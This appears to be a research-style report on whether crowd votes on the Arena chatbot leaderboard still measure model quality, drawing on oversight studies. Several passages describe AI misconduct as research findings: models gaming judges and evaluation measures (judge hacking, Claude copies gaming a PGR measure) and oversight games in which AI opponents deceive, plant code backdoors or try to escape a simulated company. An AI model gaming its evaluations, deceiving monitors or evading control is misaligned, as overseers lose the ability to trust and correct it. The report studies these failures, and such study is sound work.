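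Jung and colleagues found that the ranking for data processing and analysis had a correlation of only 0.60 with the overall ranking, compared with more than 0.93 for applied engineering. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. When the researchers asked an AI model to explain those wins, it attributed them to correctness and precision. This is suggestive, but weaker evidence than asking the voters would provide. About 30% of all prompts concerned programming and AI, and a different mix of prompts would change the overall ranking even if the models stayed the same.

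### Signs to look for

If voters are losing the ability to tell which answer is better, the scores at the top should bunch together. In May 2026, according to Moondra and colleagues, 50 points separated first place from fiftieth. By Arena's formula, the leader would win about 57% of decisive votes against the fiftieth-place model (not the 53% they state). But scores also bunch together when models are about equally good, when voters click at random, or when the prompts are too easy to separate the models. In a small 2024 test by Chiang and colleagues, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 in 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python but in only 53% on film recommendations. Bunched scores are evidence of voters' limits only if experts or tests with known answers still find a gap between the same models.

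A gap between lay and expert rankings is more direct evidence, especially if it widens with each generation of models. In the calculation with leaning guesses, the lead stays at 191 points among experts but falls from 57 to -11 among voters. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to fact-check a sample of battles as experts. The experts and the crowd agreed on the order of the models but not on the size of the lead. GPT-4-Turbo beat a much weaker model in 81% of the crowd's votes and in 87% and 89% of the two experts' votes. However, experts may differ from the crowd only because they have different tastes or more time. The same doubt applies to AI judges. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that two larger Anthropic models agreed with Arena votes less than cheaper models did, and suggests that they may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation. They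 could also have preferences unrelated to correctness.

Voters should also agree with experts less often as prompts get harder. If voters always pick the better answer when they can tell and guess evenly otherwise, they will agree with a perfect expert 70% of the time when they can tell in 40% of comparisons (f = 0.4), and 55% of the time when they can tell in 10% (f = 0.1). Hard prompts may also lack a settled answer, so that experts disagree among themselves, as Chiang and colleagues' two experts did in 10% to 20% of cases. Agreement between voters and experts should therefore be compared with how often experts agree with one another on the same prompts. Agreement among lay voters is a poor guide, because a shared misconception raises it.

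Finally, ranks may come to depend heavily on style, so that models change places when Arena applies style control. Voters who cannot compare the substance of two answers can still compare their presentation. But a clear layout helps make an answer useful, and better models may also write longer answers for good reasons, so the adjustment may remove some real quality. When both answers are correct, voters are right to choose the clearer one. It would be more useful to examine battles in which one answer is wrong and see how often that answer wins because it is better presented.

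## What does research on weak supervisors predict about when lay preference fails?

How much votes mislead depends on the kinds of mistakes voters make, but Arena has no record of which votes were mistakes. Some researchers get around this by putting a weak AI model in the voter's place and giving it questions with known answers. This lets them count its mistakes and measure what happens when a stronger model is trained on its judgments or tries to convince it that a wrong answer is right.

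### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The best-known experiment of this kind is OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested whether people could train AI systems that surpass them, using a small language model in place of the people. They first trained the small model on a task with correct labels. The small model then labelled new examples, some of them wrongly, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision.

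They expressed the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student - supervisor) / (ceiling - supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels. In a side experiment, an image classifier from 2012 identified 56.6% of photographs correctly. A stronger model trained on the classifier's labels reached 64.2%, and the same model trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. The student therefore beat the classifier by 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, a PGR of about 42%.

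A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of zero. Nearly all the students scored above zero, a result Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalization. They suggest that a large model has already learned much of what it needs from its earlier training on text, so it needs the labels only to identify the task. The share of the gap that students recovered varied greatly between tasks.

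| Task | Gap recovered by simple training on weak labels |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as common-sense reasoning | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

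The last task is the closest to voting on Arena, because it used the comparisons that OpenAI trained ChatGPT's reward model on. If, for example, the supervisor had predicted 60% of people's choices and the ceiling had been 75%, a student that recovered a tenth of the gap would have predicted only 61.5%.

In that task, however, people's choices served as the correct labels, so the experiment measured how well a weak model could teach a strong one to predict human preferences. It did not test whether those preferences matched the quality of the answers. The results suggest that comparisons of chatbot answers are hard to learn from an unreliable judge, but they don't show how reliable human judges are.

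Burns and colleagues improved on these results. On the language tasks, they rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chatbot preferences, training the student further on the text of the answers, without labels, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. They reached a PGR of 30% to 40% by also stopping the training at the best moment, but they needed the correct labels to find that moment. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes.

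### What later work has added

The strongest student in 2023 was GPT-4, which today's models have overtaken, but the main pattern has held up in theory. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived mathematical bounds on the student's errors and traced the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training goal. It advises choosing a supervisor whose confidence matches how often it is right, and not training the student for too long.

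Better methods can raise these low figures, though. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a test on chat data from April 2026, in which a model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) supervised one with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

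This is a striking improvement, but the AI researchers had help that a crowd leaderboard lacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, each of the nine copies had access to an evaluation server. Calculating a PGR requires correct labels. Anthropic reported in its technical account that the copies gamed the measure in unexpected ways. It also warned about methods that fit one test too closely. The Decoder's headline adds that the results "vanished in production".

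*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) returned to the task most like voting, in which reward models are trained on a weak supervisor's choices between pairs of answers. As its title indicates, a student's gains on familiar data can fail to carry over when the preferences shift. Arena's votes can shift in this way because its users and their questions change, as they did when Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats in May 2026.

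### From weak labels to votes

A reward model trained on votes is a student whose supervisors are the voters. As with majority votes, only random mistakes cancel out. If voters are right 70% of the time and err at random, a model that learns to predict the more likely winner can be right every time. But if they all err on the same 30% of questions, the model will learn those mistakes and be right only 70% of the time.

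Burns and colleagues tested this by comparing sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. In a simplified test on science questions, students trained on randomly wrong labels became much more accurate than the labels. When the researchers instead built the supervisor so that the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, the student hardly improved on it. In another test they put the wrong labels on the longest questions, and the student learned the pattern quickly. When they wrote the supervisor's opinion into every question, which made it very easy to copy, the average PGR across the language tasks fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

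A preference for long or confident answers would be easy to copy in the same way, since length and tone are visible in the text. Burns and colleagues found, encouragingly, that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, but they doubted that this would hold with human supervisors. Language models learn from human writing, so they may be much better at predicting human mistakes than the mistakes of a small model. The researchers suggested checking this by having eight-year-olds label the examples.

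Arena's ranking benefits less from weak-to-strong generalization than a reward model could. Like a reward model, the Bradley-Terry calculation learns from votes and averages out random mistakes, but it doesn't use the text of the answers. It also contains no knowledge of housing law, so it has no basis for overruling the tenant who voted for the wrong deadline. The good results on language tasks depended on student models that already had a lot of knowledge, so they are encouraging for developers who train models on votes but not for people who read the ranking.

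### How oversight falls as the gap grows

Another group of experiments leaves out the training and measures how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They scored every model separately in each role, using the same formula as Arena, and compared these game scores with the models' Arena scores, their measure of general ability. They assumed that a model's game score rises in a straight line with its general ability, except below a level where it cannot play at all and above a level where further ability makes no difference.

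| Game | The overseer's task | How game scores changed with general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players must find the one secret enemy among them | Rose for both, faster for overseers | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right answer after three rounds of argument | Rose for judges, flat for debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden fault in a computer program | Rose for both, faster for opponents | 10.0% |
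| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Rose for overseers, nearly flat for opponents | 9.4% |

At a gap of 400 points, the debate judge does barely better than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. The debate figure is much higher than the others, but they aren't directly comparable because random play almost never wins the other games.

These estimates already allow for outside help, since they assume that a trusted weak model may check a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, with the number of links chosen to give the best result. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so two links that each succeed 76% of the time give a chain that succeeds 58% of the time. On Arena, voters judge the strongest models directly. Since the best chain could consist of a single link, an overseer working alone could not do better than the figures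 in the table under the same assumptions.

The figures are also projections. The models' Arena scores ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so Engels and colleagues could test gaps of at most 274 points, and they extended the fitted lines to reach 400. They also instructed the overseers' opponents to try to win by deception. In an Arena battle, both models try to give a good answer, so a voter who knows less than they do may still do better than the overseers in these games.

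### Does the gap matter, or the judge's own skill?

Leaderboard voters stay much the same from year to year while the models improve. If a judge's accuracy depends on the gap between judge and model, votes should become less reliable with every generation of models. If it depends on the judge's own skill instead, votes on a given kind of question could stay as reliable as they are now.

The straight lines Engels and colleagues fitted allow for two possibilities. If opponents and overseers gain equally from general ability, only the difference in their abilities affects who wins. If opponents gain nothing, only the overseer's ability matters. Debate and Wargames came close to the second case. In the backdoor game, more capable opponents won more often, but mainly because more of their tampered programs worked. Among the programs that worked, the overseer was no more likely to miss a fault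 planted by a stronger model.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also found that better models generally made better judges. They had four language models judge answers to nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, as the adviser. When they later kept the judge fixed and compared debaters of different strengths, stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate, although a wider gap in ability between debater and judge should have made it less accurate.

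In open consultancy, a single adviser argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. On questions where judge and adviser had the same information, the adviser chose correctly 84% of the time, but the judge found it equally convincing when it was wrong. A judge who always agreed with such an adviser would also be right 84% of the time without catching any of its mistakes. Arena voters have one advantage over such a judge, because they see two answers and a disagreement between them can alert a voter that one is wrong.

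The models in that study are now old. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a weaker judge usually faces a wider gap too. Separating them requires pairings for which they predict opposite results. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) set up such pairings in October. Judge hacking means a model learns to win a judge's approval without giving better answers.

Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. An AI judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and the model's reward rose with the judge's confidence that the solution was right. Wang tested 12 pairings of a judge with a model in training. The judges accepted a growing share of answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this, but average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12. In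 one pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%.

Even the best judge missed errors that a patient reader would catch. One problem asked how many pictures three children had drawn in total. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

Wang measured the depth of hacking as the share of a judge's initial resistance to wrong answers that disappeared. The best judge accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers at the start and about 47% after 100 to 150 steps of training. Its rejection rate fell from 84% to about 53%, a loss of 31 points out of 84, or a depth of about 0.37. A much weaker judge went from accepting 45% to accepting 99%, a depth of about 0.98.

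Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less deeply. The rank correlation between judge accuracy and depth was -0.69, with a 95% interval from -0.94 to -0.14. (A rank correlation of -1 would mean the more accurate judge was always fooled less.) The correlation between depth and the gap was weaker, at -0.30, and its interval ran from -0.80 to 0.34, so the true correlation could easily be zero.

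Wang had also planned two comparisons of how fast the judges were fooled. If the gap between judge and model determines how fast this happens, a judge that is further ahead of the model should take at least as long to be fooled. In both comparisons, it was fooled sooner.

| Model in training | Judge | Judge's size relative to the model | Training steps until depth reached one half |
|---|---|---|---|
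| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 6.3 times | 26 |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 4.9 times | 90 |
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.1 times | 19 |
| 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.0 times | 37 |

In the first comparison, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over its model than the 7-billion-parameter judge did, but it was fooled about 3.5 times sooner. In the second, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge had the larger lead but was fooled about twice as soon. The order was the same when Wang measured the lead by skill instead of size.

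This is the most direct evidence against the idea that the gap alone decides the outcome, but it comes from a narrow setting. The models were tiny by current standards, the only subject was school mathematics, and each pairing had just two to four training runs. The planned comparisons were descriptive, and with 12 pairings Wang could not formally separate the effect of judge accuracy from that of the gap. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, and the one exception solved about as many problems as the model did. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges who know less than the model, which is the case that matters for lay voters.

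Wang's results also suggest that skill and gap are not independent. Four of the judges assessed both models, and all four were worse at telling right from wrong among the stronger model's answers. Accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.68 for the weakest of the four and from 0.89 to 0.87 for the best, where 0.5 is guessing. A judge's skill thus depends partly on which model it is judging, because a better model can make mistakes that are harder to see.

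Size is a poor guide to this skill. Three judges from different developers, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, reached depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the same model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) likewise found that a judge's general ability did not predict whether debate would help it. Debate helped when the judge checked what the critic said and the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, which gave it something to teach the judge. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

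The most useful measurement for a leaderboard is therefore how often voters can identify the better of two answers from current models in each subject. Voters' education and the models' scores cannot replace this measurement. A housing lawyer may still be a good judge of answers about rental deposits long after a tenant no longer is, even though both are comparing the same models.

### When oversight studies rely on the leaderboard

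Engels and colleagues measure general ability with Arena scores, which are based on votes, so their results can't simply be applied to current Arena scores to estimate how well voters are judging. They call the scores a reasonably reliable but imperfect stand-in for general intelligence, and suggest that some weaker models departed from the expected pattern because the scores reflect what people like as well as how able the models are.

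Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also rely on leaderboards, including Chatbot Arena, to show that the debater in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is stronger than the AI judges. They call this a limited measure of the difference.

The circularity does little harm when the models are far apart. The model behind ChatGPT in early 2025 was clearly more capable than a model with 3 billion parameters, and nobody needs a precise score to know that. The circularity matters more when the studies are used to find out when voters fail. If voters can judge only a tenth of prompts, a true lead of 191 points can show up as 17, as calculated earlier. Oversight would then seem to break down at a much smaller gap than it really does. If voters' guesses favored the weaker model, it could even score higher than the stronger one.

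Researchers can avoid the problem by testing the models on questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues did this for each pair of debater and judge. On a set of visual logic puzzles, for example, the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. This method works only on questions with an answer key, and those are the questions where voters are least needed to rank models.

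None of this work gives a date or an Arena score at which lay votes fail. Voters have no Arena score, so nobody can say how many points separate them from the models. A threshold taken from an AI judge would not transfer to voters either, even if their accuracy were similar. In Wang's experiment, a judge with an accuracy of 0.74 ended up approving nearly every wrong answer. The Arena voters studied by Jung and colleagues were right in 74% of mathematical battles where only one answer was correct. But the judge scored solutions one at a time and had a model trained directly against it, while the voters compared two answers to a question of their own.

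## Do the votes still track quality?

The most direct way to check the votes is to show the same pairs of answers to people who know more or take more time, and count how often they agree with the original voter. Teams that included Arena's founders did this for text in 2024, for questions about images later that year, and for web search in 2025. In most of the comparisons, voters agreed with experts slightly less often than experts agreed with one another. Newer models have overtaken all the models in these studies, so the evidence about today's leaders is less direct.

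### How often experts agree with voters

For the text study, Chiang and colleagues randomly drew 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, had faced either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were graduate students, who spent three to five minutes fact-checking each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) had three experts give their own preferences in 100 battles about images that users had uploaded.

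| Battles | Expert agrees with voter | Expert agrees with expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo against Llama 2 13B | 73% and 78% | 90% |
| GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% |
| Image questions, ties excluded | 72% | 77% |
| Image questions, ties included | 56% | 59% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. But in the battles with GPT-3.5-Turbo, one expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert.

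The image figures allow a rough estimate of how often voters and experts picked the better answer. If every battle has a better answer and people make their mistakes independently, two experts who are each right 87% of the time will agree in 77% of battles, including the 2% where both are wrong. A voter who is right 80% of the time will agree with either expert in 72%. On these assumptions, voters picked the better answer 80% of the time and experts 87%. Both figures are too high if voters and experts fall for the same attractive mistakes.

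The text figures need more caution because GPT-4-Turbo was so much better than its opponents. Against Llama 2, voters chose it 81% of the time and one expert chose it 89% of the time. If they had chosen at random at those rates, they would still have agreed about 75% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with about half the time for two equally strong models. They actually agreed 73% of the time. In the other three comparisons between voters and an expert, agreement was 5 to 12 percentage points higher than such random choices would produce. The study therefore shows that voters could recognise a much better model, but it is weaker evidence that they could tell which answer to a particular question was better.

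Chou and colleagues also compared whole rankings. They computed one from 516 judgments by four doctoral students, and it had a correlation of 0.87 with the voters' ranking. The 17 models ranged from the best commercial systems of 2024 to small open ones, so many of the differences between them were large. Over such a range, the correlation can be high even if the students and voters disagree considerably about the order of the top few models.

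In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had three experts judge 100 battles between models that could search the web. The experts agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, excluding ties. The comparison was meant to confirm that users were not voting at random, which would have produced 50% agreement. The researchers do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one, and they found that users favoured answers with more citations even when the citations did not support the claims. An expert who disagrees with a user may also have misjudged what the user wanted.

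These figures are too imprecise to show whether agreement is falling. With 100 battles, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so 72% and 68% could easily reflect the same underlying rate. The tasks and the instructions to the experts also differed.

Surge AI reported a much worse result after reviewing 500 Arena votes and disagreeing with 52% of them. If every vote had picked a winner, voters would have done no better than a coin toss. The margin of error for 500 votes is about four points, so chance does not explain the difference from the other studies. But Surge AI did not explain how it selected the votes, who reviewed them, how it counted ties, or how often its reviewers agreed with one another. Ties alone could account for much of the difference. When Chou and colleagues included ties, experts disagreed with users in 44% of battles and with one another in 41%.

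Surge AI's business gives it an interest in finding fault with public votes, while Arena's founders wanted to show that their votes were sound. But Arena's founders described what they did, and Surge AI didn't give the same details, so its figure is weak evidence against theirs.

### Harder prompts and abler voters

Since November 2025, Arena has published a separate ranking that counts only votes on what it calls expert prompts. If ordinary voters miss differences that better-informed voters notice, models with similar general scores should have scores that are further apart on this ranking. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the two rankings for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025 with style control, and shows one pair much further apart on the expert ranking.

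| Model | General score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 1465 | 1440 |

On general prompts, Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points, which means winning about 51% of decisive votes. On expert prompts, Claude led by 105 points, or about 65%. Arena describes this as a gain of 85 points for Claude and a loss of 25 for Grok. The 110-point change in the gap between them is the more solid result, since only differences between scores have meaning.

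Newer models generally did better with experts. OpenAI's GPT-5 models gained points and its GPT-4 models lost them, while Anthropic's recent models gained the most. Models that work through a problem at length before answering, which Arena calls thinking models, had a median gain of 15 points, while the others had a median loss of 9. One would expect this if the expert ranking responds more to capability. But Grok 4.1 lost points, while the older Grok 4 gained 22, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained more without thinking than with it.

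The implications of these results for voters depend on how Arena identifies an expert prompt. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk about Arena's data, Arena researcher Gostev (2026) said that Arena starts from nearly six million prompts and classifies them to find the harder, realistic tasks that people with expertise carry out. This procedure labels the prompt rather than its author, although Arena's help page refers to prompts "created by expert contributors", which suggests that the company knows who the experts are. Under the procedure Gostev described, an engineer's detailed question about a failing bridge joint would probably qualify, but so might an exam question pasted in by a student who cannot judge the answer.

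The expert ranking therefore changes both the prompts and the voters. Harder prompts separate models that handle easy ones equally well, even if the voters are no better informed. People who write such prompts probably also know more about the subject, so they may catch mistakes that others miss. Telling the two effects apart would require showing lay voters the same expert prompts and answers. If lay voters also preferred Claude Opus 4.5 about 65% of the time, the difficulty of the prompts would explain the gap, but if they split evenly, the voters' knowledge would explain it.

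Either way, votes on expert prompts have little effect on the general ranking. Local AI Master, a website of guides to AI models, reports that expert prompts are the hardest 5.5% of all prompts. If that is right, raising a model's win rate on them from 49% to 65% adds less than one percentage point to its overall win rate.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard, Showdown, which collects votes inside a general chat application. The application occasionally asks users to compare the model they are already talking to with a randomly chosen opponent. Showdown offers a cleaner comparison because Scale AI included the same three Claude models with and without extended thinking, which lets a model do more computation before it answers.

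| Model | Score without extended thinking | Score with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1094 | 1067 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1066 | 1039 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1075 | 1033 |

Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 all scored lower with extended thinking. Part of the drop comes from Scale AI's adjustments. Users tended to favour answers that took longer to load, and correcting for this lowers the scores of slower models. But extended thinking brought no consistent gain even before any adjustment. The two versions of Opus 4.1 tied for second place and the two versions of Opus 4 tied for sixth, while Sonnet 4 was fifth without extended thinking and seventh with it.

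Lack of education is an unlikely explanation. Of Showdown's users, 89% had a college degree and 57% had an advanced or professional one. They also saw some benefit in extended thinking, since the thinking versions won more of the direct comparisons on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to affect the ranking. An AI model rated the difficulty of prompts on a five-point scale, and most rated three or lower, meaning a school or undergraduate education was enough to deal with them. Coding made up 12% of prompts and reasoning tasks 4%.

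These results suggest that most everyday prompts did not need the extra thinking, but they do not show that voters would notice every improvement on hard prompts. A history degree does not qualify a user to check a proof, and Scale AI did not compare the users' choices with correct answers.

### Two models level at 1503

A year after Arena's expert comparison, its general ranking again placed models close together even though other measures separate them. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by a Chinese technology news site, gives the text leaderboard for 16 to 22 November 2026. These are five of the top ten models.

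| Place | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 |

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 that month as its strongest generally available model, while Opus 4.6 was several generations old. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, ranked Fable 5.2 at its highest setting first among all models. Arena's voters had no preference between the two. Given sampling error, the true difference could be about 9 points in either direction, so Fable 5.2 would win between 49% and 51% of decisive votes against Opus 4.6. A week later, IT之家 reported scores of 1502 for Fable 5.2 and 1503 for Opus 4.6.

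Voters may not be able to tell that Fable 5.2's answers are better. Or its answers to ordinary requests may be no better, because Opus 4.6 already handles those well. The tests Fable 5.2 wins may also measure abilities that aren't needed in a short chat, such as working through a long task without losing track.

Arena's other leaderboards support the last of these explanations. On the web development leaderboard, where voters can open and use what the models build, Fable 5.2 came first with 1824 points. Opus 4.6 was not in the top ten, which ended at 1743, so any score it had was at least 81 points lower. By Arena's formula, Fable 5.2 would win at least 61% of decisive votes between them. So voters can see a clear advantage for Fable 5.2 in work they can try themselves. Fable 5.2 also led clearly on the agent leaderboard, which combines technical errors with users' reactions. Its net improvement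 was 27.4%, compared with 19.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 in second place.

The same pattern appears elsewhere. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026), Fable 5.2 led by 67 points on 55 tasks that involve building interactive 3D scenes. Gemini 4 Argon was second on Arena's text leaderboard but only eleventh in the agent ranking described in 杨's *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (2026). Anthropic promoted Claude Opus 4.8 for programming agents and multi-step reasoning, but in late November it scored 1482, 21 points below the older Opus 4.6. Developers now put much of their effort into work that takes hours and uses software tools, and votes on text answers reflect little of that work.

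Tests of professional work also rank the models differently than voters do. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law. It ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first and called Gemini 4 Neon "still overrated". On Arena's text leaderboard, Neon was third and no OpenAI model was in the top ten. This doesn't make the voters wrong, because someone who wants a recipe or a polite email may be better served by Neon, and the people who choose the tasks for a professional test also decide what it rewards.

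The evidence does not rule out that voters also miss real differences in text answers. Web page and agent tasks differ from text tasks both in the skills they require and in how easily a user can check the result. Fable 5.2 might write better legal or medical answers than Opus 4.6 in ways that lay voters overlook. Testing this would require experts to judge a sample of text battles between the two models, separately for easy and hard prompts. If the experts also split evenly, the models are equally good at what Arena's users ask, but if they prefer Fable 5.2, voters are overlooking real differences in quality.

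Close scores at the top were also described earlier as a possible sign of failing judgment. In early September, IT之家 reported that Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points and Opus 4.6 had 1505. The top ten spanned at most 15 points. By late November the span was 26 points, and Google's new models had opened a lead over the rest, so voters could still tell some new models from the old ones. Over these three months, at least, the top scores did not move steadily closer together.

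### Votes on models that never changed

Voters might also become worse judges over time, because they grow careless or because different people start voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this with 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only pairs of models that stayed the same throughout, either because the developer sold a fixed, dated version or because the model's weights were public. Any change in the verdict on such a pair had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

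The researchers treated each vote as two judgments. The voter first judges whether the better answer meets their standard, and chooses "both are bad" if it doesn't. If it does, they vote for that answer. The first judgment is absolute and the second is relative, so one can change without the other.

Voters became harsher in their absolute judgments. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

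In 2024, the stronger model in each pair won 66.5% of decisive votes, with no trend up or down. Between January and mid-August, that share could have shifted by at most 1.9 points in either direction (95% interval), while "both are bad" verdicts became about 14 points more common. If voters had become careless or less able to tell the answers apart, the stronger model's share should have moved towards 50%. It did fall by as much as 9 points in the months after May 2023, but that period had few votes, covering a small set of early models.

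Chen and colleagues checked several other explanations for the harsher verdicts. Verdicts still grew harsher when they compared only easy English prompts, when they controlled for the prompt's subject and difficulty, and when they looked within periods between changes to the site's design. Verdicts from people who voted from the same internet address over at least a month also grew harsher, by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. The most likely explanation is that better models elsewhere had raised people's expectations, although voters may also have learned to spot more flaws.

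This is good evidence that Arena's voters did not become worse at ranking a given pair of models. It does not show that they could judge better models equally well, because the models in each pair did not change. The data also end in August 2024, before developers released the first models trained to reason at length. And the researchers defined the stronger model by its score in the same votes, so the steady 66.5% shows that voters were consistent, but not that they were right. The figure would have been just as steady if most voters had always favored confident but wrong answers.

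Other research finds that the votes do respond to capability. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, used Arena data to estimate how much users had gained from better models. Improvements in the models' intelligence accounted for 61% of the gain for the average user and 71% for coding. Other qualities also mattered, but shares this large would be surprising if voters could no longer recognise a more capable model. These are averages over many models, however, and voters may still struggle to tell the best models apart, because the differences between them are the smallest and hardest to see.

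The rate of "both are bad" votes fell in Arena's later figures, whereas it rose in those of Chen and colleagues, because the models were no longer held fixed. Gostev looked only at battles between the top 25 models. Before reasoning models appeared, users rejected both answers in about 17% to 20% of these battles. The rate fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, and then to about 9% by early 2026. On expert prompts about software, the rate fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

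If users' standards have continued to rise, the models must have improved by more than these figures suggest. In the earlier period, rising standards hid nearly all the progress. The average model on Arena in August 2024 would have won about 78% of the time against the average model of May 2023, but the share of "both are bad" votes across all battles rose from 19.4% to 20.6%.

But rejections could also have fallen because users no longer notice what is wrong with the answers. If undetected mistakes explained most of the fall, it should be steepest where users find answers hardest to check. Gostev found the opposite in some cases. Dissatisfaction with answers in mathematics, where many mistakes are easy to catch by calculation, started at 25% to 27% and then dropped sharply. It fell much less on expert prompts about medicine, law and finance, where it may take a professional to find a mistake.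 Gostev suggests that developers may have concentrated less on these fields.

That pattern fits real progress in the models better than worsening judgment among voters. But the prompts changed along with the models, and Gostev notes that people now ask much harder questions. A "both are bad" vote records only the faults the user noticed. If both models give a patient the same outdated advice about a drug, and the patient has no reason to doubt it, the battle will count as a success.

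## What do voters reward when they cannot check an answer, and what follows when models are trained on their votes?

Voters who cannot tell which of two answers is right can still see which is longer, better laid out or friendlier, and which has more references. Answers with these features tend to win more votes on Arena. Most of the measurements cover battles of every kind, so they show what voters like in general, not what decides a vote when voters cannot check the facts. But the fewer mistakes voters can spot, the more their votes will depend on other features of the answers. Arena can partly adjust its ranking for such preferences. The preferences do more harm when developers choose or train models to win votes, because the models themselves then change to suit what voters like.

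In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI models to judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Anyone can see that an answer is short or clumsy, but to notice a factual error, a reader has to know the subject or check the claim.

### How style control works

Arena's founders introduced style control in August 2024 to separate what a model says from how it says it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model: their length and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For a battle between models A and B, the equation becomes

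ln(odds that A wins) = (bA - bB) + g1 × z1 + g2 × z2 + g3 × z3 + g4 × z4

Here bA and bB are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each g is the effect of that difference on the vote. Without the g terms, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, with one unit of strength equal to about 174 Arena points.

The differences are proportional. If xA and xB are the lengths of the two answers, the length difference is

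z = (xA - xB) / (xA + xB)

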